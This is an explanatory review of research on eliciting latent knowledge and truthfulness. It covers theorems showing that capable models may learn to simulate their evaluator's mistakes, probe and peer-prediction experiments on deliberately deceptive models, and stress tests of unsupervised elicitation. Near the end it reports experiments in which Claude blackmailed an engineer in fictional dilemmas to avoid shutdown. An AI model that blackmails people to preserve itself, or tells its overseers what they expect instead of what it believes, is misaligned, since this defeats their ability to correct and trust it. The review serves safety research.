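| The diamond stays in place | "Yes" | "Yes" |
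| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | "No" | "No" |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data, because people would label the last row wrongly. If people mislabel any of the training data, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces their mistakes. If they make no mistakes, the two reporters have the same loss.

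### Proposed fixes

One remedy is to penalise some feature that only the human simulator has. A penalty on complexity counts against the human simulator because it needs a model of how people reason, but the direct translator can be complex too, depending on the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, it may take a very long description to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond in a room. A description of human reasoning stays the same length however large the predictor grows, so at some point the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two. Christiano and colleagues had more hope for a penalty on computing time, because the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, but they still found possible cases in which the human simulator would be faster.

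These counterexamples show that a method can fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal once they find one plausible scenario in which it fails, because they want a method that works however training shapes the model.

In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, held a contest for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of the 197 entries by the counterexamples that defeat them. In one entry's example, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a picture of the untouched vault. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The human simulator answers "No" nine times and then "Yes", although hardly anything has changed. The entry therefore penalises reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state changes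 only slightly.

However, a small change in the predictor's internal state can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, adding the single word "not" may mean the diamond is gone. The direct translator's answer should then change sharply, and the penalty counts this against the translator.

Other entrants suggested starting with a predictor so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer. Developers would then strengthen the predictor gradually and reward the reporter for changing as little as possible at each step. The Alignment Research Center connects this with a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest because this takes only small updates. But a predictor may acquire a new way of representing the world, for example by tracking whole objects where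 it used to track particles. The direct translator would then have to learn to translate the new representation all at once, and it may be simpler to add a human simulator for that part. The reporter would then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor represented them.

Another idea is to train a model on the judgments of increasingly good evaluators, such as people who have had a minute, an hour and then a month to investigate, and hope that it extends the series to the truth. The model might instead learn to imitate an evaluator further along the series who still misses certain kinds of tampering. Labelling each judgment with the evaluator's quality helps somewhat, but the model could then learn how evaluators of each quality reach their judgments, and nothing in the data determines what it does with a label that no real evaluator ever had. *Evaluation-Conditioned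 Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models. It trains a model under oversight of varying quality, tells the model that quality, and aims to draw out its idea of an "ideal" evaluator when it is used. The problem with unseen labels applies to this last step, because nobody can supply an ideal evaluator's judgments as training data.

### Causal influence diagrams

Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of what a model knows, and argued from cases where the answer seemed obvious. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) replaces these cases with definitions and theorems.

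They describe the world with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, decision nodes for the agent's choices, and utility nodes for its reward. An arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it chooses. The diagram also specifies how probable each fact is given its direct causes. Once we add a policy, which is a rule for choosing, the diagram determines the probability of every outcome.

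In their main example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, but nobody measures it. The diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements and from the measurements to the answer, but none from sunshine to the answer, so the measurements are observable for the agent and sunshine is latent. The developers see only the same measurements, so they cannot directly reward a correct answer about sunshine, and the diagram can have no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

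Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. Neptune's position was latent for the astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. In ELK, the variables that matter are latent for the people asking the questions. The AI may know more about these variables because it has more data or draws better conclusions from the same data. For example, a drone's operator may receive every point from its laser scanner but be unable to interpret them.

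A distribution shift is a change to the probabilities at one or more nodes. For example, the wind gauge might jam and always show zero. An agent is robustly capable if it follows the best possible policy under every shift, an ideal that real models don't reach. If its reward depends on the actual wind, a robustly capable agent that learns of the fault will estimate the wind from the other measurements instead of repeating the gauge's reading.

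### When honest answers are true

Friedl and colleagues define the honest answer as the agent's best guess. If Y is the variable in question, y is an honest answer when

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations)

for every other value y′, where P is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 40%, rain 35% and fog 25% is honest if it says "It was sunny", even though it considers this statement more likely false than true. "I don't know" doesn't count as honest, because it is not a value of the variable. The definition is thus less demanding than that of Evans and colleagues in one respect and more demanding in another.

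An honest agent can be wrong because it lacks information or because it misjudges the information it has. Friedl and colleagues imagine a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. If he always reports their call, he is honest but still makes a mistake 1% of the time. Another referee, whose linesmen are perfect, is also honest if he overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes someone has bribed them.

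**Theorem 4.1.** In suitable environments, if the agent's observations determine the answer, then above some level of capability its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

The proof relies on a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent that does almost as well as possible under every shift must have learned an almost correct causal model of its environment. Let δ be the most expected reward that the agent loses, under any shift, compared with the best policy. The agent's probabilities then differ from the true ones by at most about Cδ, where C is a constant that depends on the environment. If the observations determine the answer, the right answer has a true probability of 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − Cδ and gives each wrong answer at most Cδ. Once Cδ is below one half, the right answer is the agent's best guess.

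Few real questions meet the condition, since even linesmen who are right 99% of the time leave some doubt about the answer. But a perfect evaluator that rewards true answers encourages honesty even when the agent can't always be right. Suppose a referee trusts his linesmen and is rewarded for each call that an infallible video review confirms. His best policy is to follow the linesmen, which is also the honest policy.

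### Predictable mistakes

Friedl and colleagues model an imperfect evaluator by adding a node E for the evaluator's best guess. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator always answers with its best guess of E, and a human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person.

Suppose that training consists of 100 history questions, five of them about when canals opened, and that the evaluator always mistakes the year digging began for the year a canal opened. The model knows the right answer to every question and has also learned that the evaluator makes this mistake. It scores 95 if it answers honestly and 100 if it gives the answers the evaluator expects, such as that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, when digging began, instead of 1869.

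**Theorem 5.1.** If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it is an evaluation simulator.

A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth. Reward depends only on matching the evaluator's answer E, so the best policy always gives the most likely value of E. A robustly capable agent follows this policy, and its beliefs are close to accurate for the reason given under Theorem 4.1. So when the evaluator makes a learnable mistake, the agent says something it does not believe.

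If the evaluator instead has a 5% chance of getting each question wrong, and nothing indicates which ones, the true answer has a 95% chance of matching E on each question. Honesty then earns 95 on average, the most any policy can. The error rate is the same as with the canals, but the model no longer gains by lying. So a developer who knows only how often the evaluator is wrong can't tell whether it rewards dishonesty.

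The kind of error the evaluator makes also matters. In this model the evaluator accepts only its own answer, so each time it is wrong it accepts a false answer and rejects the true one. These false rejections lower the score for honesty. The encyclopedia checker described earlier accepted both 1859 and 1869, so honest answers would still get full marks. When an evaluator makes only false acceptances, dishonest answers can at most score as well as honest ones.

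Christiano and colleagues suggested penalising an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better, and training an AI critic to point out ways the person might be mistaken. People would then withhold judgment more often and reject fewer true answers. But the training would not penalise falsehoods that nobody felt sure about.

### A perfect record in training

If we replace the five canal questions with others that the evaluator gets right, the honest model and the evaluation simulator both earn 100. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that under every training condition, the policies that are best for one goal ("say what is true") are also best for another ("say what the evaluator judges to be true").

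**Theorem 5.2.** Suppose the evaluator never makes a mistake under the training conditions but does under some other condition. If the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof considers an agent that matches the evaluator as well as possible under all conditions. The evaluator is always right during training, so the agent's answers there also match the truth as well as possible. The agent therefore counts as robustly capable, and an indifferent strategy may produce it. Under the condition where the evaluator errs, the agent repeats the error. It is still as capable as before, but its goal is to match the evaluator rather than the truth, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

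Held-out questions from the same source can't distinguish the two models, because both would pass with no rejections and no accepted falsehoods. The earlier bound on falsehoods then reduces to its shift term, which is 0.05 if canals make up 5% of the questions in real use and nothing else changes. The honest model still makes no errors, while the simulator is wrong 5% of the time, the maximum the bound allows.

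### How far the theorems reach

Theorem 5.2 gives no probability, so its "may" could mean anything from a one-in-a-billion chance to a near certainty. The theorem also depends heavily on the word "indifferent", which Friedl and colleagues use to mean that, as far as the developers can tell, training could produce either agent. In practice, training changes an existing model in small steps, so it reaches some solutions much more easily than others.

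The paper's abstract goes further than the theorem by stating that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. But the theorem would not apply to a training process that reliably favoured honest agents, because such a process would not be indifferent. The theorem does show that a capable model need not be honest even if its evaluator made no mistakes in training, so developers need some further reason to expect honesty.

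Theorem 5.1 covers every robustly capable agent and doesn't require indifference. However, a single learnable mistake is enough to make an agent dishonest by the theorem's standard, and the proof concerns only the conditions in which that mistake occurs. The theorem therefore doesn't show how far the dishonesty spreads. A model that memorised the evaluator's answers to the five canal questions and told the truth about everything else would also earn 100.

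The argument also assumes that training finds the policy that earns the most reward. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al*, includes an objection to this kind of assumption. Rewards strengthen the computations that led to the rewarded answers, and this need not produce a policy that exploits every error in the grading.

Under group-relative policy optimisation, the training method described earlier, a model might not exploit an error in its evaluator. Suppose the model almost always answers 1869, the correct year, and answers 1859 once in 10,000 samples, but the evaluator accepts only 1859. If the model writes 64 answers to the question, the chance that any of them is 1859 is about 0.6%. Otherwise all 64 answers receive zero reward, so every advantage is zero and the model keeps giving the correct year. The model becomes more likely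 to exploit the error with more training, or if it learns the evaluator's pattern of error from questions about other canals and applies it here.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. This sets aside the difficulty of translating between different representations of the world, which Christiano and colleagues considered a crucial part of ELK. The theorems show that a problem remains even when translation is easy.

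Economists have long known how to reward honesty in a single transaction. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. Friedl and colleagues explain why such schemes don't solve ELK. The auction works because the winner receives the object, but people want honest answers from a trained model that gets no reward for giving them.

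### The reply from inductive bias

Inductive bias is the tendency of a training process to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a post that predates the theorems, argues that with perfect data this bias may favour the truth. Even if a model has to reason like a person to find the answers, "figure out the answer" seems a simpler goal than "predict what people think", which adds a step. The post accepts that training increasingly favours predicting what people think as human biases become more visible in the data.

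How many mistakes such a bias could withstand depends on its strength. As a rough illustration, suppose training selects whichever solution has the shortest description, and the honest solution is 1,000 bits shorter than the simulator. An honest model could match the evaluator perfectly by adding a list of exceptions. With 100,000 questions, each exception takes about 17 bits to specify, so the honest model with its list stays shorter up to about 60 predictable mistakes. If the evaluator predictably gets 1% of the questions wrong, the list needs 1,000 exceptions, and the honest solution would have to be about 17,000 bits shorter than the simulator before adding the list.

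Nobody knows the size or even the direction of this bias for a real language model, and real training doesn't simply choose the shortest description. But Christiano and colleagues drew the same general conclusion, that a process biased towards honesty would tolerate a small amount of error in the data. They wanted to know how much error it would tolerate before worrying about data quality. They also suggested finding the few training examples that most push the model towards simulation, and relabelling or discarding them.

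The post's main point is that a reporter can answer hard questions wrongly without trying to please people. A reporter trained only on questions that people can answer may learn to reason for itself, much as people do, and then fail on harder questions because it lacks the ability to answer them. In this view, the reporter's goal matters less than whether it uses what the predictor has already worked out. In a language model, the knowledge gained from predicting text serves as the predictor. Later experiments have measured how well training on easy questions carries over to hard ones.

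### The reply from internal states

The theorems concern feedback on behaviour, so they leave open whether developers could read the truth from inside a model. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make systematic mistakes if the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob's answer is "true" only when the first digit of the stated sum is one too high, so Bob accepts 230 + 145 = 475.

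The researchers then trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations at one layer and estimates whether a statement is true. On Alice's questions, what is true and what the model will say are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either one. This recreates the ambiguity of ELK on a small scale.

In the middle layers, the probes mostly learned to detect the truth. Each probe's score is the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in score between the untruthful and the truthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79, which recovered 75% of the gap between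 probes fitted to Bob's mistakes (0.53) and probes fitted to the truth on Alice's questions (0.87).

In later layers, the probes sometimes followed what the model was about to say instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on questions like those in training, a choice that requires no labels from Bob's contexts. For their main results, they taught the mistakes with fine-tuning that changes a model only slightly. When they adjusted all the parameters instead, the best method's share of the gap on the harder test fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model.

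These results show that a model can give wrong answers while still representing the right ones in a form that probes can read. They are weaker evidence about a model that has learned to simulate its evaluator during long training, because these models were trained to make mistakes only after they had learned from ordinary text, and a name in the question signalled when to make them. The researchers also confirmed that the probes worked by using the true answers to the hard questions, which developers could not do for questions that nobody can answer.

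*Two challenges for ELK* raises the more basic difficulty of telling a model's beliefs apart from its other representations. A model that predicts people well also has to represent what people think, and this representation matches the truth on any question that people answer correctly. A probe could find either the model's own beliefs or its representation of what people think, and *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* notes that the latter may be easier to translate. Developers can also train a model against lie detectors that read its internal states, which has led to honesty in some settings and not in others.

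## Training on small sets of truthful answers

When several goals fit the training data equally well, the theorems don't determine which one a model will acquire. Researchers have studied this question by training models on small sets of true answers, sometimes as few as ten, and testing them on other subjects or harder problems. People check the training answers beforehand, so the evaluator's errors have little effect on training, and the experiments show what a model infers from correct examples.

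### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) published *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 short questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They wrote the questions so that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. GPT-3 gave its superstitious answer about broken mirrors in response to one of these questions. When another asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3 replied that it can help.

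Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that have a high probability in the text the model learned from. A larger model learns that text better, so it may repeat more superstitions even though it will usually do better on problems like 1,241 × 123. Consistent with this explanation, the largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

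These scores don't estimate how often a model says false things in ordinary use. Lin and colleagues tested their early questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right. They kept 437 questions and used the experience to write 380 more. They also count an answer of "No comment" as truthful. If an answer must be informative as well, the person's score falls to 87% and the best model's to 21%.

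The answer key is not perfect either. An outside reviewer disagreed with it on 7 of 100 questions, though Lin and colleagues suspect the reviewer was wrong about some of them. A difference between two models that both score above 93% might therefore reflect errors in the key. The questions and reference answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training. So a high score from a current model is weak evidence of truthfulness. The two best-known transfer experiments with TruthfulQA date from 2023 and used models much weaker than today's.

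### Transfer to new topics

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) reports one of these experiments. The researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to a random 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164. The facts in the training answers didn't help with the test questions. For example, knowing that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't tell you whether a single day's weather reflects the climate. But the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. When the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on false answers instead, the share fell to 10%.

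These figures come from GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues trained to classify answers to TruthfulQA questions as true or false. The researchers also judged the answers themselves, and they were stricter:

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers to TruthfulQA | 74% | 58% | 59% |
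| False answers to TruthfulQA | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

A random split puts questions from the same category in both the training and the test set. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment but held out whole groups of categories, such as 283 questions on specialised subjects including law, health and economics. Truthfulness on the held-out categories rose almost as much as when training covered every category. Training on about 160 questions worked as well as training on 650.

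Practice at answering questions doesn't explain why fine-tuning made Alpaca more truthful. The researchers also fine-tuned it on the same number of questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and MS MARCO, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. Few of these have a popular wrong answer. This training left truthfulness about the same or made it worse.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues explain the transfer with the persona hypothesis. A language model learns from text by many sources, such as health agencies, newspapers and conspiracy websites. A source that is right about vaccines is more likely than others to be right about the climate, and reliable sources also tend to share a style. A model can predict text better if it infers what kind of source the text came from, so it learns to represent reliable sources as a group, or persona. Fine-tuning on true answers then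 makes the model write like a reliable source on any subject. A few examples are enough because they select a persona the model already has and don't need to teach it new facts.

If this is right, the model should settle on a persona while it reads the question. The researchers trained probes on Alpaca's activations to predict, from the question alone, whether its answer would be truthful. The best probes reached an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%, which was better than guessing but far from reliable.

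A second test used invented arithmetic, in which each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if an operator truly meant addition but a source treated it as subtraction, the source would give 1 instead of 5 when applying it to 3 and 2. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on equations from four sources. In one version, two sources used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and the other two at most 20%. In the other version, each source was reliable on a different set of operators, so no source was reliable in general. Probes were much better at detecting whether the network was about to give a true answer in the first version, even for operators not used to train the probes. This suggests that truthfulness carries over between subjects only if the same sources tend to be right about many subjects.

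If the hypothesis is right, a model that writes like a reliable source will also repeat the mistakes that reliable sources share. Joshi, Rando and colleagues leave open whether the persona represents truth or only features that accompany it, such as a formal style.

Alpaca may also have learned something simpler. The researchers note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. A model could pick up this habit from 160 examples and apply it to every category. The last column of the table tests for this with 83 questions about misconceptions from a different collection. There, training on true answers raised the score by only 5 percentage points, and the margin of error on each score is about 10 points. Training on false answers lowered it by 23 points. The evidence that truthfulness carried over beyond TruthfulQA is therefore weak, while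 the evidence that untruthfulness did is fairly strong. This matters for an evaluator that shares popular misconceptions, because its errors on some subjects could make the model less truthful on others. (In the experiment, every training answer was false, which is far worse than a typical evaluator.)

### Ordinary instructions and common misconceptions

The other 2023 experiment seemed to support the opposite conclusion. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) studied reward models, which are classifiers that predict which of two responses is better. Developers use them as automatic evaluators to train other models. Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, to make this prediction on one dataset and tested it on another, for 69 pairs of datasets.

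In most of the pairs, the two datasets were very different. After training on Python programming problems, the model chose the better answer to 84% of questions about US history. Other pairs tested whether the model had learned to recognise responses that follow the instruction, or only a feature that such responses usually have. For example, when one dataset offered the responder $100 for disobeying, a model trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient response. Such models also did poorly on TruthfulQA and tended to prefer responses that repeated human misconceptions and reasoning errors. On average, accuracy was 85% of what direct training on the test dataset achieved when the datasets were merely different, but only 53% on the pairs designed to expose such failures, which is close to guessing.

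The fine-tuned model often made the same choices as a much cruder rule, which picks the response to which the original language model assigns a higher probability. It agreed with the rule on 70% of the test examples but chose the right response on only 66%. Clymer and colleagues tentatively suggest that fine-tuning makes the model attend to features that are common in internet text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner. Larger models did better when the training and test datasets merely differed, but not on the pairs designed to expose failures.

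The two experiments are easier to reconcile if we look at the controls in the first one. Training Alpaca on trivia and search questions was much like training a reward model on ordinary instructions, and it too left the model prone to common misconceptions. On ordinary questions, the true answer is usually also the popular answer and the one a helpful person would give, so the training data doesn't favour truth over the alternatives. On TruthfulQA, the true answer and a popular one differ by design. A model fine-tuned on those answers has a reason to stop repeating popular beliefs, and this can carry over to other misconceptions. (The experiments also differ in that Alpaca wrote answers while the reward models only chose between them.)

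A few hundred questions where popular opinion is wrong may therefore teach a model more about truthfulness than many thousands of ordinary ones. But human evaluators are most likely to get these questions wrong, and no one can write truthful training answers for misconceptions that nobody has noticed.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers may also want a model to answer questions that are too hard for their evaluators. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) notes that even people who have PhDs or are studying for them get up to 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong. One solution is to train only on easy questions, which people can label correctly, and hope that the model also becomes more accurate on hard ones.

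To test this, Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions that already had answers, covering school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general knowledge, and arithmetic word problems. They sorted the questions by seven measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They then trained a model on easy questions only, trained another copy on the same number of hard questions, and tested both on other hard questions. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

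(accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training)

Suppose a model gets 50% of college questions right without training, 60% after training on college questions, and 58% after training on high-school questions. Training on the high-school questions has then recovered 80% of the gap between no training and training on college questions.

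In the main experiments, which used the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%. In some experiments, Hase and colleagues only put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. In others, they used 160 examples to fine-tune the model or to train a classifier on its internal activations. They also tried trivially simple examples in the same format as the test, and found that performance depended on the difficulty of the examples, not only their format. They conclude that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question.

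The benefit shrank when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, solved eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

Training on easy questions can even work better than training on hard ones if the hard ones have more labelling errors. Hase and colleagues mislabelled some of the training answers, at twice the rate for hard questions as for easy ones. Once the error rates reached 20% and 10%, training on easy questions gave better results on the hard test. So if an evaluator becomes less reliable as questions get harder, a developer may do better to leave the hard questions out of training.

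A model can recover a large share of the gap and still be inaccurate. In the example above, it gets 42% of the college questions wrong. Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that the test questions were in Llama 2's original training data, so some of the correct answers may have come from memory. Finally, people had to know the answers to all the test questions to score them. On such questions, an evaluation simulator that predicts a competent expert's answers would do as well as an honest model.

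### Stress tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test sets make such methods look better than they are. They tested easy-to-hard training and unsupervised elicitation, which uses no labels. One unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search, searches the model's activations for a direction that gives confident and opposite scores to a statement and its negation. Another, bootstrapped prompting, has the model label a set of examples, then relabel them several times with its previous labels in the prompt. These methods assume that truth is the most prominent pattern to be found.

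They tested the methods under three conditions that they expect in real use:

| Challenge | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Something other than truth stands out | A character in the prompt agrees with one of two solutions to a maths problem | Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods |
| The training examples are nearly all of one kind | 99% or 100% of the command sequences in training are safe, and the test includes malicious ones | Only easy-to-hard training did well, and only with the larger model |
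| Some questions have no answer the model could know | A mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements | Every method was about as confident about politics as about maths |

The researchers chose at random which solution the character agreed with, so the agreement gave no information about which one was right. When they instead added extra punctuation to one of the solutions, accuracy changed by less than 5 points for most methods, perhaps because opinions affect a model more than punctuation does. The researchers also asked for the factual correctness of political statements from a fact-checking website, but nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. The exceptions combined the scores of many simple probes. Those combinations didn't solve a similar problem with online comments, where most methods detected toxicity even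 when the researchers asked about sexual content.

The one-sided training sets are a problem for contrast-consistent search because of how it prepares its data. It makes two versions of every statement, one ending in "Yes, this is true" and one in "No", and subtracts each group's average activation to remove the effect of the words themselves. If every training statement is true, every "Yes" version is correct and every "No" version is incorrect, so subtracting the averages also removes the difference between correct and incorrect. As expected, the method did worse on maths problems when all the training solutions were right. But it did no worse than usual when all of them were wrong, even though the same reasoning applies.

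The researchers measured the chance that a method ranked a random safe command sequence above a random malicious one. With one-sided training sets, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion. The one-sided training set didn't affect this probe because the researchers had trained it instead on statements about which of two numbers is larger.

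Political value judgements have no right answer, so a good method would give them scores near the middle and give maths solutions scores near the extremes. Almost all the spread in the scores would then come from maths. Maths would account for 50% of the spread if a method were equally confident about both, and it accounted for less than 60% with every method that lacked access to the right labels. A summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

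These results do not contradict those of Hase and colleagues. Going from comparing numbers to detecting malicious commands is a much bigger jump than going from high-school to college science, and Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning the whole model. Some of their data was artificial, such as the mixture of maths and politics. But the results point to a danger with any method of this kind. Developers would use it where they have no correct labels, so if it fails, they may not find out until the failure does serious damage.

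### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Another way to train without correct labels is to compare several models' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a technique called peer prediction, which economists developed to get honest reports from people when nobody can check them. A small language model, the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer is. It then sees a second model's answer to the same question and makes a new estimate. The second model's score is

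log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer).

Suppose the first model answers that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, and the expert initially gives this answer a probability of 0.2. If the second model's answer raises the probability to 0.6, the second model scores ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. If the second model's answer is misleading and lowers the probability to 0.1, the second model scores about −0.7. Each model takes a turn in each role, and its scores are averaged. The expert only needs to judge whether one answer makes another more or less likely, which it can do without knowing when the canal opened.

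Qiu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model. They first fine-tuned it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, then answered questions from a collection of about 37,000 on subjects from medicine to law. The expert had only 135 million parameters. For each question, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and trained the deceptive model to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Training on 120,000 such pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy on held-out questions. This worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

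In separate evaluation tests, direct judges did worse than guessing on deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally detected deception better as the size gap grew.

Qiu and colleagues also proved that honesty is an equilibrium, which means no model can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest. The basic theorem assumes that all the models and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem relaxes this assumption if there are enough participants and experts with representative beliefs. Neither theorem covers models that coordinate their lies. For example, if all the models swapped true and false answers according to a shared code, their answers could still predict one another well.

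Honest answers can still be false. If most of the models wrongly believe that the canal opened in 1859, an answer of 1859 will usually help the expert predict the others' answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed model can often guess where others will go wrong, so a detailed correct answer might still score well. But the experiment doesn't test this, because three of the four copies were trying to answer correctly and the deceptive model had known the answers before its fine-tuning. The training had little effect on ordinary Llama models. The method can restore truthfulness that a model has lost, but there is no evidence yet that it corrects errors that all the models share.

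### How broad is the effect?

The experiments so far test whether training a model to answer one set of questions truthfully makes it answer others truthfully. Truthfulness also depends on habits such as weighing evidence fairly and admitting confusion, and training one of these might improve the rest. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, examined this possibility. It defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge its own beliefs through reasoning. For example, a model in 1543 that had learned from church texts that the sun goes around the earth would be honest if it said so, but a truth-seeking model would also consider the astronomical evidence.

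The study lists seven ways to fall short:

- hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail
- avoiding conclusions that might offend
- repeating common wisdom
- confirmation bias
- reasoning towards what the user already believes
- holding inconsistent beliefs
- making claims too vague to test

The researchers found promising measures for all but the last. They then trained models to do better on one measure and tested them on others. In about half the cases, the training didn't help or made the model worse. Only two combinations showed a substantial benefit, and each used training and test questions from the same field. For example, training a model to be consistent on conceptual questions also made it less confused about them. Across system prompts (standing instructions to the model), accuracy at forecasting events did not correlate with accuracy at reviewing academic papers.

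One training method produced large improvements on other measures and in other fields, mostly because the model learned to reason at greater length. The researchers listed the considerations in a text by a human author and rewarded the model for the share of them that it mentioned. If the text raised ten points and the model mentioned six, the reward was 0.6. Adding other points or reaching a different conclusion did not lower the reward. The training seemed to make the model better at generating considerations, but not clearly better at judging them. The researchers describe the study as preliminary, and several of its measures rely on a language model as judge, whose ratings correlated with people's ratings at about 0.6.

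*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides more thorough evidence, from research on how models act. The researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. An older version, Claude Sonnet 4, behaved badly in 22% of cases. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the training examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%, and with more such examples it fell to about 1%.

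Training on cases like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice worked better, though these look quite different from the test, where Claude itself has to act. The advice examples improved the test score as much as the largest set of test-like cases did, with less than a twenty-eighth of the text, and gave the best overall result in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

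Other training material was even less like the test. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In other experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues measured harmful actions, so their results may not hold for false statements. But the danger they identify would also apply to a truthfulness test. If a developer trains a model on questions that closely resemble the test, the model's score can improve while it remains just as untruthful elsewhere, and the developer no longer has a good way to notice.

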